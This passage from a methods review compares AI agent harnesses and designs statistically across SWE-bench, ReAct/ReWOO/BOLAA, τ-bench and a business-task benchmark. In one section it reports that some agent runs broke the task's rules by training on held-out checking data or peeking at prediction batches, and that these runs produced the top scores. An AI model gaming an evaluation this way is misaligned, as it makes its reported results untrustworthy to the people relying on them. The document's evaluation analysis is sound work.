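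This is a single pair of runs, and they had many later chances to diverge too. Runs that differ in text also usually reach the same result. With Devstral-2 in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, all five attempts succeeded on 49.1% of tasks (pass^5) and all five failed on 23.8% (pass@5 was 76.2%), so they agreed on about 73%. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the figure was about 63%.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to differ more on longer tasks. That is plausible for the strategies agents follow, but success rates would not necessarily become noisier, because the variance of a pass-or-fail result depends only on the chance of success. It is highest when that chance is 50%.

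### One model, two harnesses and a gap of 28.6 points

In the table, Devstral-2 at its recommended temperature solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap too large to be explained by run-to-run variation. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points on these 500 tasks. It is at most about 3.2 points even if we treat the tasks as a random sample and ignore the fact that both agents ran the same ones.

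nano-agent and R2E-Gym are both plain loops, so the gap between them doesn't show that minimal designs are better. nano-agent is the research team's own minimal harness, and its documentation, ASSERT-KTH's *Nano*, lists only two tools: a restricted command line and a tool that replaces text in one file. R2E-Gym has four, according to Together AI, the company behind DeepSWE-preview's training report: a command line, a search tool, a file editor and a way to finish. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes its own harness as a minimal ReAct harness with no specialized workflow. Neither harness has a planner, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planning.

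The harnesses also had different limits on tool calls, with nano-agent allowing 500 per trial and R2E-Gym 100. Trials averaged only about 31 calls across the whole experiment, but Devstral-2 may have needed far more than the other models on hard tasks. A count of its trials that reached the limit would show how much this mattered.

At temperature 0 in R2E-Gym, Devstral-2's success rate rose from 35.4% with one attempt to 60.3% with five, close to the 63.8% it reached with one attempt in nano-agent. The model could evidently solve many of these tasks in R2E-Gym but often failed on a given attempt, as might happen if it sometimes used an unfamiliar tool incorrectly. Mistral AI's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025) reports 72.2% on the same benchmark and recommends following the practices for the company's own harness. The low single-attempt rate in R2E-Gym therefore seems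 more likely to come from a poor fit between model and harness than from a general weakness of R2E-Gym.

Results for the other two models support this reading. At their recommended temperatures, both scored higher in R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B by 7.5 points and DeepSWE-preview by 3.0. Familiarity with the harness doesn't fully explain this pattern, because DeepSWE-preview had trained in R2E-Gym but gained less from it than Qwen3-32B, which had not.

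Nano-agent leads by an average of 6.0 points across the three models. If we treat these models as a sample of models in general, the standard error of that average is about 11 points, and with only three models the 95% interval extends nearly 50 points to each side. We therefore can't conclude which harness is better in general, even though the experiment measured the gap between harnesses very precisely for each model.

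### One task with 52 runs per pairing

A benchmark with 500 tasks averages out much of the noise in individual tasks, but a company that wants an agent for one particular job does not get this benefit. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) therefore studies a single task, with each run as one trial. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has to improve the prediction. It can train the program on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check it on 100,000 from 2006, with up to 40 counted experiments. The final score comes from another million flights from 2006 that the agent never sees.

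The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The starting program scored 0.7148.

The three studies total 584 runs. The most informative one combined three coding harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so a typical run differed from its pairing's average by about as much as the highest pairing average differed from the lowest.

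The pairings probably differ, since the widest gap between their averages is about four standard errors, but small comparisons often favor the weaker one. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka drew three runs from each of two pairings with the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the best harness from the worst would take about 66 runs of each with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 113 with GLM-5.3 Flash, and 39 with GLM-5.3, a larger model from another of the studies. Ranking all three harnesses would take more runs, because the gaps to the middle one are smaller. They chose the gaps they compared after seeing the data, which tends to make gaps look larger than they are.

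Changing the model had a clearer effect. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, or 7.1 standard errors, but one run of each would still favor the smaller model 28% of the time. The gain was 0.0152 with pi and 0.0055 with OpenCode, so OpenCode had the highest average with the smaller model and pi had the highest with the larger one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had not planned to test this pattern, and it was no longer clear when they scored the same programs on flights from 2007.

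Costs also varied between identical runs. Three runs of Hermes with one model cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices. A few runs were still enough to show very large differences between agents. With that same model, pi averaged $0.08 per run and Claude Code averaged $1.86, mainly because the provider's discount for repeated input hardly ever applied to Claude Code.

### The highest scores and the value of retries

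Ten of the 312 runs in the study of six pairings broke the task's rules. In five, the agent added the 2006 checking data to the training data. In the other five, its program computed statistics from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. These ten runs included the study's seven highest scores. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the spread between pairing averages.

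The five runs that trained on the checking data did affect the order of the harnesses, however. Four of them came from Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. Over all runs, Hermes had the highest average with that model, 0.7427 against OpenCode's 0.7417. Among runs that followed the rules, OpenCode led by 0.7400 to 0.7379. Excluding runs because of what happened in them can bias an estimate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by reporting variation both for all runs and for those in which the agent made a genuine attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka likewise recalculated their main results under four exclusion rules.

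Running an agent a few times can produce a better program even when the runs are too few to show which agent is better. If a user rejects any attempts that break the rules and keeps the program that does best on the checking data, the median final score rises from 0.7412 to 0.7493 with three attempts and to 0.7548 with ten. Most of the benefit is protection against a bad run, since ten attempts raise the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

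The gain from three attempts, 0.0081, is larger than the widest gap between two harnesses with the same model, 0.0067. Without a control that gets the same number of retries, researchers could therefore easily mistake the effect of extra attempts for that of a better design.

Retries worked well here because the checking data came from the same year as the final test and ranked the programs in almost the same order. On flights from 2007, three attempts improved the median by only 0.0022, and the programs kept about a third of their improvement over the starting program. The size of the noise is also specific to this task, and 52 runs of one task cannot show which harness does better on others.

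### Choosing between more tasks, more trials and more models

Some of the uncertainty in a comparison comes from agents finding different tasks hard. Milletarì and Kundu stress that a task's success rate measures its difficulty for one particular agent, and another agent may do better or worse on it. Statisticians call this an agent-by-task interaction. If *I* is its variance, the earlier formula for a paired comparison becomes

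variance of the difference = 2(*I* + *W*/*m*)/*n*

where *I* replaces *V*(1 − *r*) and the other symbols keep their meaning. In the example with 50 tasks, *I* was 0.03 and *W* was 0.10, or 12% and 40% of the total variance of a single outcome.

The choice of agent accounts for only a tiny share of the variance in single outcomes. If one agent succeeds 45% of the time and another 55%, that share is just 1%. The design can still matter when its share is this small, but an experiment needs many outcomes to measure its effect.

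In the example, *W*/*m* falls to the size of *I* after three or four trials per task. After that, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the interaction, and only adding tasks can reduce it. If adding a task costs *c* times as much as one trial by each agent, the most efficient number of trials per task is about √(*cW*/*I*), which is about six when *c* = 10.

Claims about a design in general also have to hold across models, which more tasks or trials alone cannot show. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied the equivalent problem for rankings of models. For 22 agent benchmarks, it calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of models meant to hold across harnesses scored only 0.148 to 0.841.

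With *n* tasks and *h* harnesses, their formula for the noise in a model ranking is

noise = (model-by-task variance)/*n* + (model-by-harness variance)/*h* + (remaining variance)/(*nh*)

The middle term does not shrink as *n* grows. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by at most 0.097. To compare designs instead of models, we can swap the roles of model and harness, so that *h* becomes the number of models. Devstral-2 is an extreme case of this interaction, and we could run it on thousands more tasks without learning whether other models also do better with nano-agent.

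The high reliability of fixed pairs is compatible with Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's inability to rank theirs with a few runs. Hardy and colleagues' benchmarks cover 33 to 307 tasks each and include both weak and strong models, which are easy to tell apart. A benchmark can reliably rank pairs that differ this much and still fail to separate two harnesses around the same model. The data also contain few repeated trials of the same agent on the same task, so Hardy and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining variance was noise between identical trials and how much came from particular models suiting particular harnesses on particular tasks.

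## First comparisons: ReAct, ReWOO and BOLAA (2022–2023)

The best-known early comparisons of agent designs come from three papers published in 2022 and 2023. The models they tested are much weaker than current ones. Each paper reports average scores from about one run per agent per task, without confidence intervals, so we have to work out from the published numbers which differences are larger than chance would produce.

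### ReAct with its thoughts deleted

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mainly with PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model that is no longer in service. Their prompts included a few worked examples in which people had written out thoughts, actions and observations. They removed the thoughts from these examples to create the act-only agent, and removed the actions and observations to create a chain-of-thought prompt, with which the model reasons in writing and answers from memory.

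The first two benchmarks test knowledge. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, and in FEVER the agent judges whether a claim is true, false or impossible to settle. The agents could fetch the first five sentences of an article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or submit an answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
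|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat act-only by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER, too little to show that the thoughts helped. In an appendix, the same ReAct agent scored 29.4% on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, and the gap between that score and the one in the main table is larger than ReAct's lead over act-only. With 500 questions, a 1.7-point lead would be significant in a paired test only if one agent was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 4% of the questions.

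ReAct scored 2.0 points below plain chain of thought on HotpotQA. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck in loops, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Invented facts caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Yao and colleagues concluded that alternating between thoughts and actions kept the model closer to the facts but made its reasoning less flexible. ReAct led chain of thought by 4.6 points on FEVER, where looking things up was more useful because a claim may be wrong in one small detail.

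The two combined methods scored highest, but they could use 21 sampled answers as well as a ReAct attempt. The fair baseline is therefore the majority vote, which they beat by at most 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER.

The ranking also depended on the model. With two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four methods when the models only had examples in their prompts, but the best after they were trained further on 3,000 successful transcripts.

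### Six prompts on ALFWorld

The thoughts made a much larger difference on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The agent types commands to complete tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it on a counter. In one published game, the act-only agent picked up a knife and tried to clean it before walking to the sink. It then repeated the same few useless commands until the game ended. The ReAct agent wrote down that it had the knife and needed to go to the sink next, and it solved the task.

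Yao and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each of six types of task. Choosing two of the three, in either order, gives six prompts for each type, and they played all 134 test games once with each set of prompts. ReAct solved 71% of the games with its best set, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. Act-only solved 45% with its best set. On average, ReAct's score was 62% higher than act-only's in relative terms, which suggests act-only averaged roughly 35%.

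The best, average and worst figures measure sensitivity to the prompt, not variation between identical runs, because every trial used different examples or a different order and the model always chose its most probable next token. The range from 48% to 71% probably understates this sensitivity, since all six prompts for a task type draw their examples from the same three.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the best prompts are chosen overall or separately for each type of task. ReAct's best set overall beat act-only's by 26 points. The paper also lists each design's best result for each type, and these average 75% for ReAct and 64% for act-only, a gap of about 11 points.

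The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. ReAct's average fell from 57% to 48% when the thoughts in the examples covered only the current goal and subgoal. Those thoughts did not cover when a subgoal was complete, what came next or where an object was likely to be.

The last benchmark, WebShop, is a simulated online store with 1.18 million products. ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for act-only. The standard error of that difference is at most about 3 points, even without pairing the results by task, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. However, each design had only one prompt, and the ALFWorld results show how much another example might have changed the scores.

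Thoughts therefore helped PaLM on both interactive benchmarks, at least with these prompts. The absolute scores are a poor basis for judging later work. In 2026, Oota and colleagues ran plain ReAct agents with two much newer models in a different harness, and the agents solved only 44% and 54% of ALFWorld tasks.

### How ReWOO plans before it looks

ReWOO divides the work between a planner, workers and a solver. Xu and colleagues tested it mainly with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. One of their HotpotQA questions asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. In shortened form, the planner's output was:

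```
#E1 = Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]
#E2 = LLM[name of the 1989 comic book, given #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 film version]
#E4 = LLM[maker of #E2, given #E3]
```

1. The planner writes all four lines in a single model call, before it has seen any article.
2. The first worker fetches Polito's biography, which mentions several films, and stores it in `#E1`.
3. The second worker is a separate call to a language model. The harness pastes the biography into its prompt, and it answers "The Rocketeer", which goes into `#E2`.
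4. The harness replaces `#E2` in the third line with that title, and the third worker fetches the article on the film.
5. The fourth worker, another model call, reads the article and answers "Dave Stevens".
6. The solver receives the question, the plan and all four results, and gives Dave Stevens as the final answer.

ReAct reached the same answer with two searches and three model calls, whereas ReWOO needed four. ReWOO's savings in this kind of task therefore come from its shorter inputs.

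If the biography had not mentioned the right film, the second worker would have had to guess, and the remaining steps would have built on its guess. Xu and colleagues found failures of this kind. In one, the plan relied on a search result to give a person's age, but the result didn't include it.

### ReWOO's accuracy and token use

Xu and colleagues compared the two designs on six public benchmarks and on SOTUQA, their own set of questions about the 2023 State of the Union address. They gave both the same tools and example questions, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was correct in meaning.

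| Benchmark | ReAct, % correct | ReWOO, % correct | ReAct, tokens per question | ReWOO, tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| Physics questions | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| Sports questions | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |
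| SOTUQA | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO used between 24% and 80% fewer tokens than ReAct. The difference was largest on HotpotQA, where ReAct sent six long examples about five times per question. ReAct's examples also contained passages from Wikipedia, while ReWOO's contained only plans. A ReAct prompt with fewer or shorter examples would have reduced the difference.

The accuracy results are weaker. The paper reports an average absolute gain of 4.4% on the six public benchmarks, but the scores in its table differ by an average of 2.6 points. The larger figure is close to the relative gain. Only the 7.2-point lead on TriviaQA, which had 1,000 questions, is clearly too large to be chance. On the 53 physics questions, ReWOO led by one question.

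ReWOO led on all seven benchmarks. If the two designs were equally good, one or the other would win all seven only about 1.6% of the time, so ReWOO probably had a small advantage in this setup. But its lead on HotpotQA depends on how answers are graded. When an answer had to match the reference exactly, ReAct led 32.2% to 30.4%.

Some of ReWOO's advantage may also have come from the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. Xu and colleagues examined 100 HotpotQA failures from each design and found that 18 of ReAct's had hit this limit, compared with none of ReWOO's. If that rate held for all of ReAct's failures, the limit affected about 107 of the 1,000 questions. ReAct would have matched ReWOO by answering one in seven of these correctly. Many of the affected trials were already repeating the same steps, so a higher limit might not have helped. Still, the limit makes this comparison a poor guide to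 how the designs would perform with today's models, which can read far longer inputs.

Neither design was always better than using no tools. On TriviaQA, the model got 80.6% right by answering directly, 14 points more than with ReWOO. Chain of thought also beat both designs on arithmetic. Xu and colleagues found that extra tools tended to make results worse. In 17 of 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but not with seven, ReWOO had misused a tool, for example by searching for a celebrity on the restaurant-review site Yelp.

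### What happened when every tool failed

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found" on HotpotQA. ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct used 851 more tokens per question, and ReWOO used 111 fewer. In ordinary trials, Xu and colleagues had seen ReAct switch back and forth between two failing tools until it ran out of tokens. ReWOO can't get stuck like this because it runs each planned step once and then answers.

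The difference is far too large to be chance, but the test covers only a total outage, when an agent that notices the failure has no working tool to switch to. If only one tool fails, ReAct can try another, while a fixed plan continues with an empty result. Both agents also did much worse than the same model without tools, which got 37.8% right. Telling the agent to answer from memory when every tool fails might therefore have helped either design more than changing its control flow.

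In all seven benchmarks, the agent answers questions and never has to change anything in its environment. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ReWOO would be impractical for a game like ALFWorld. A planner told to put a vase in a safe doesn't know where the vase is, so it would have to write a plan that searches every drawer and shelf.

### BOLAA's grid of 15 models

*BOLAA* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested several agent designs with each of 15 models. Twelve were open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and three came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. Each combination of design and model attempted 900 WebShop tasks and 300 HotpotQA questions.

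Five of the designs use a single agent. "Zero-shot" in their names means the prompt describes the actions but contains no worked examples. The planning designs write a plan at the start and keep it in the prompt as advice. In the sixth design, also called BOLAA, a controller passes each step to either an agent that writes search queries or an agent that clicks. Liu and colleagues left it out of the HotpotQA test because the actions there were hard to separate.

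Scores are average rewards between 0 and 1. On WebShop, the reward is the share of requested attributes that the purchased product has, and on HotpotQA it measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The table shows the average of each design's published scores over the 15 models and the number of models for which it scored highest.

| Design | Examples | Thoughts | Plan | WebShop reward | Models won | HotpotQA reward | Models won |
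|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot act-only | No | No | No | 0.162 | 0 | 0.173 | 3 |
| Zero-shot with thoughts | No | Yes | No | 0.156 | 0 | 0.158 | 0 |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | No | 0.260 | 1 | 0.240 | 11 |
| PlanAct | Yes | No | Yes | 0.309 | 1 | 0.176 | 1 |
| PlanReAct | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.314 | 2 | 0.185 | 0 |
| BOLAA | – | – | – | 0.423 | 11 | – | – |

On WebShop, BOLAA scored highest with 11 of the 15 models, including all three from OpenAI. Its best score was 0.657 with gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with 0.548 for the best single agent using that model. The standard error of a score can't exceed 0.017 on 900 tasks, so many of these leads are too large to be due to chance. But they don't show that two agents are generally better than one, because Liu and colleagues didn't match the number of calls or tokens. They also list giving the controller a language model as future work, so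 its choice between searching and clicking seems to have relied partly on rules written by people who knew how the store worked.

ReAct's advantage over the zero-shot single-agent designs seems to come mostly from its examples. Adding examples to the zero-shot design that writes thoughts turns it into ReAct, and this raised the average reward by 0.103 on WebShop and 0.082 on HotpotQA. The two zero-shot designs differ only in whether the model writes thoughts, as do PlanAct and PlanReAct. In these pairs, adding thoughts changed the average reward by between −0.015 and +0.009 across both benchmarks.

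Adding a plan to ReAct raised the average reward by 0.055 on WebShop but lowered it by 0.055 on HotpotQA. If we treat the 15 models as a sample of models in general, the 95% intervals run from −0.006 to 0.115 for WebShop and from −0.091 to −0.019 for HotpotQA, so the harm on HotpotQA is better established than the benefit on WebShop. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because several of the models are closely related. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan written before the agent has looked anything up encourages the model to invent facts.

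Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with ReWOO's on HotpotQA for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model both experiments used, despite the apparent conflict. With that model, ReAct and PlanReAct scored almost the same in their grid, at 0.323 and 0.319. Planning lowered scores mainly with the open models, such as Llama-2-70b, which fell from 0.356 with ReAct to 0.180 with PlanReAct.

Design also made less difference to the stronger models. On WebShop, the best and worst single agents' scores differed by 0.07 to 0.11 for each OpenAI model and by 0.43 for Llama-2-70b. With the zero-shot act-only design, Llama-2-70b's searches brought up the right product in 33% of the tasks, close to the best rate of any design, but its average reward was 0.012, so its main difficulty was clicking correctly rather than working out what to look for. Worked examples can teach a model how to use an interface, and newer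 models need fewer of them.

### Which claims survived later tests

Written thoughts do not always improve an agent. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, repeated the ALFWorld comparison with newer models. They also tried replacing the reasoning in the examples with general encouragement ("placebo thoughts"), and using examples from a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

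| Model | Act-only | ReAct | Placebo thoughts | ReAct, examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games and the other two only 60. Only GPT-4's difference between act-only and ReAct is clearly larger than chance would explain, and it favors act-only by 43 points. ReAct's lead with GPT-3.5-Instruct is especially doubtful, because *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, reported 44.7% for that agent instead of 50.7%. The content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for Claude, which did much worse with placebos.

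The last column shows a far larger and more consistent effect. ReAct almost stopped working when neither example matched the type of task, even though the house and the commands stayed the same. Bhambri and colleagues also repeated the WebShop comparison, but no agent solved more than 8% of the tasks with either design, so the scores are too low to show much about the effect of thoughts. They suspect that their randomly chosen tasks resembled the prompt's example less than the original tasks did.

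ReWOO's token savings have held up better than its accuracy gains, because the savings follow from how the design works. Researchers still use ReWOO as a baseline, for example in *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), a benchmark in which agents must find and fix bottlenecks in a user's work. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) tested a newer design in the same line. A model writes the whole workflow, ordinary code runs it, and the model repairs it only if a check shows that it needs repair, so a task takes two or three model calls.

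Across six benchmarks and four models, this design beat ReAct in 16 of 24 pairings. Twenty-four tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time, and pairings that share a model or benchmark provide less information than separate tosses. The count is therefore weak evidence that planning first is more accurate overall. Enabe found planning first most useful for looking up information and for problems that divide into parts, while ReAct was better when the agent had to adapt as it worked.

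## Customer-service tasks repeated many times: τ-bench

The first comparisons of ReAct, ReWOO and BOLAA ran each agent about once on each task. In June 2024, a team at the company Sierra led by Yao, ReAct's first author, released τ-bench, a benchmark meant for repeated trials. Its tasks include a customer, who answers the agent's questions and can change the course of the conversation.

### A database, a policy and a simulated customer

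The retail scenario has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 product types and 1,000 orders. The airline scenario has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can read and change these records only through tools, with 15 available in the retail scenario and 13 in the airline scenario.

A policy in the agent's prompt sets the rules, such as when a customer may cancel a flight. The tools enforce some of these rules, and the agent has to apply the rest. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in the airline scenario but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in retail, where the rules are closer to common sense.

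Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer. Its prompt includes an instruction, hidden from the agent, that describes the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. A successful trial could go like this:

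1. The agent finds her account from her name and zip code, then looks up the order.
2. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent can't do both.
3. The agent looks up the other versions of the bed and chair and works out that the exchange would save $41.64. Returning the bottle would save $54.04.
4. The agent tells her both amounts and asks her to confirm the return.
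5. She agrees, and the agent returns the bottle and refunds her credit card.

The grader compares the final database with the one correct result, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", so an agent that makes the right return but never mentions the second amount fails. The grader doesn't check whether the agent asked for confirmation before returning the bottle, so an agent that skips this step can still pass even though it has broken the policy.

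This grading works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

### Function calling, ReAct and act-only in 2024

Yao and colleagues compared three designs in retail, using GPT-4o and three older OpenAI models. Function calling did best with the strongest models, and ReAct beat the text-based act-only loop. They published these results as a bar chart without exact values, but the benchmark's code repository, also by Yao and colleagues, gives percentages for GPT-4o in the airline scenario:

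| Design | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 42.0 | 27.3 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Act-only, text format | 36.5 | 21.7 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| ReAct, text format | 32.5 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 16.0 |

Here act-only has a higher average than ReAct, but ReAct is slightly more consistent. If each task was run four times, which would fit the scores, ReAct solved 8 of the 50 tasks in all four trials and act-only solved 7.

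We can estimate the noise from the same table. A task with success rate *q* adds *q* to pass^1 and *q*² to pass^2, so the gap between the two columns is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which is *W*. With four trials on each of these 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two designs is 3.5 to 3.8 points. Function calling's 9.5-point lead over ReAct is probably real, but chance could explain the 4-point gap between ReAct and act-only.

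A larger repetition contradicts the original finding about thoughts. *Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (2024), a paper about training agents on their own successful conversations, averaged ten runs of the retail tasks. GPT-4o solved 65.2% with function calling, 63.1% with act-only and 54.4% with ReAct. GPT-4o-mini solved 50.8%, 44.6% and 16.9%, respectively. The standard error of a difference is at most about 2 points on these tasks, so ReAct's deficits are much too large to be due to chance. ReAct also came last in the smaller three-model comparison described earlier.

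Yao and colleagues suggest that thoughts helped because the text format was unfamiliar. Their text prompts had no worked examples, and the model had to read database records and write its actions as structured data. A thought let it work out in ordinary language what a record meant before it wrote the next action. However, the model also had to format the thought correctly. After training on successful conversations, GPT-4o-mini's ReAct score more than doubled to 36.3%, while its act-only score rose by 3 points. Part of ReAct's deficit may therefore have come from difficulty with the format.

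Function calling avoids much of this difficulty because providers train their models to use it. With function calling, GPT-3.5-turbo made an average of 2.1 calls per retail task that contained nonexistent customer, product, order or item numbers, and 6.3 in the text-based act-only loop. Function calling seems to have reduced basic mistakes that had little to do with planning or reasoning.

Thoughts can also help function-calling agents, at least with some models and prompts. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only records a thought, along with examples of how to reason about airline requests. The airline success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, and the improvement persisted up to pass^5. Without the examples, the tool raised the airline rate by less, so much of the improvement came from the examples. In retail, also without examples, the tool raised the score from 78.3%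 to 81.2%. Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in reasoning instead of the tool in most cases.

### From pass^1 to pass^8

GPT-4o with function calling solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61.2% if all its failures had come from tasks it could never solve, and 2% if every task had had the same success rate.

The drop also shows that GPT-4o sometimes solved and sometimes failed at least 55% of the tasks. A task with success rate *q* adds *q* − *q*⁸ to the gap between pass^1 and pass^8, which is at most 0.65, so a smaller share of such tasks could not have produced a 36-point gap. A better design could therefore have raised the score considerably just by making the agent reliably solve tasks it already solved some of the time.

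Yao and colleagues also read 40 failed retail trials. They blamed four on typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent used a wrong argument or gave the customer incomplete or incorrect information. It made a wrong decision about the rules in 25% and left part of the request undone in 19%.

### When the customer is at fault

Much of the variation between trials probably came from the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1, so the customer could phrase the same request differently each time. So pass^8 measures whether an agent can handle eight versions of a conversation, which is useful for customer service. But the customer can also make mistakes, such as giving wrong information or approving a product that doesn't match the request, and the agent may then fail even if it made no mistake.

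In a sample of 50 failed airline trials, Yao and colleagues blamed the simulated customer for only one. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) put the simulated customer's error rate in τ-bench's retail scenario at 40%, with critical errors at 12%. These figures measure different things, since a customer can make a mistake without causing a failure. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with people on 18 retail tasks and concluded that the simulated ones are unreliable substitutes.

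According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, so the airline scores above are only a rough guide. The leaderboard's maintainers also withdrew results for an agent whose worked examples included test tasks, according to another page, *TAU-bench Airline*. Sierra followed τ-bench with τ²-bench, which adds technical support tasks in which the customer also has tools, and τ³-bench, which adds voice conversations and fixes more than 75 tasks.

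### Thinkingbox: 507 tasks, 20 trials each

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) applied the same method on a much larger scale with Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business tasks mentioned earlier. They ran 18 models on 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support. Each model tried every task 20 times, for 10,140 trials per model.

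As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records through tools. A trial fails if any change to the database is missing, wrong or extra. Checking the database matters because many failed trials look successful. In an analysis of 12 models, 81% of failed trials ended normally after the agent had called at least one tool that changes records.

The table shows the six models with the highest pass@1. The last three columns count tasks by how often the model solved them in 20 trials.

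| Model | pass@1, % | pass^20, % | pass@20, % | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 79.1 | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 30.6 | 91.1 | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9 | 22.0 | 86.8 | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 25.4 | 88.6 | 58 | 347 | 102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 71.0 | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 93.9 | 31 | 408 | 68 |

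GPT-6 Astra was fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. It almost always gave the same result on a given task, solving 231 tasks every time and 147 never. Kimi-K3 had nearly the same pass@1, but it solved 408 tasks only some of the time, with an average success rate of about 55% on them. It solved almost every task at least once in 20 attempts, but only 68 every time.

Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved were solvable. Broken tasks therefore can't explain most of these failures. GPT-6 Astra may have misread the same rule or made the same mistake on every attempt at a task, in which case more attempts would not help.

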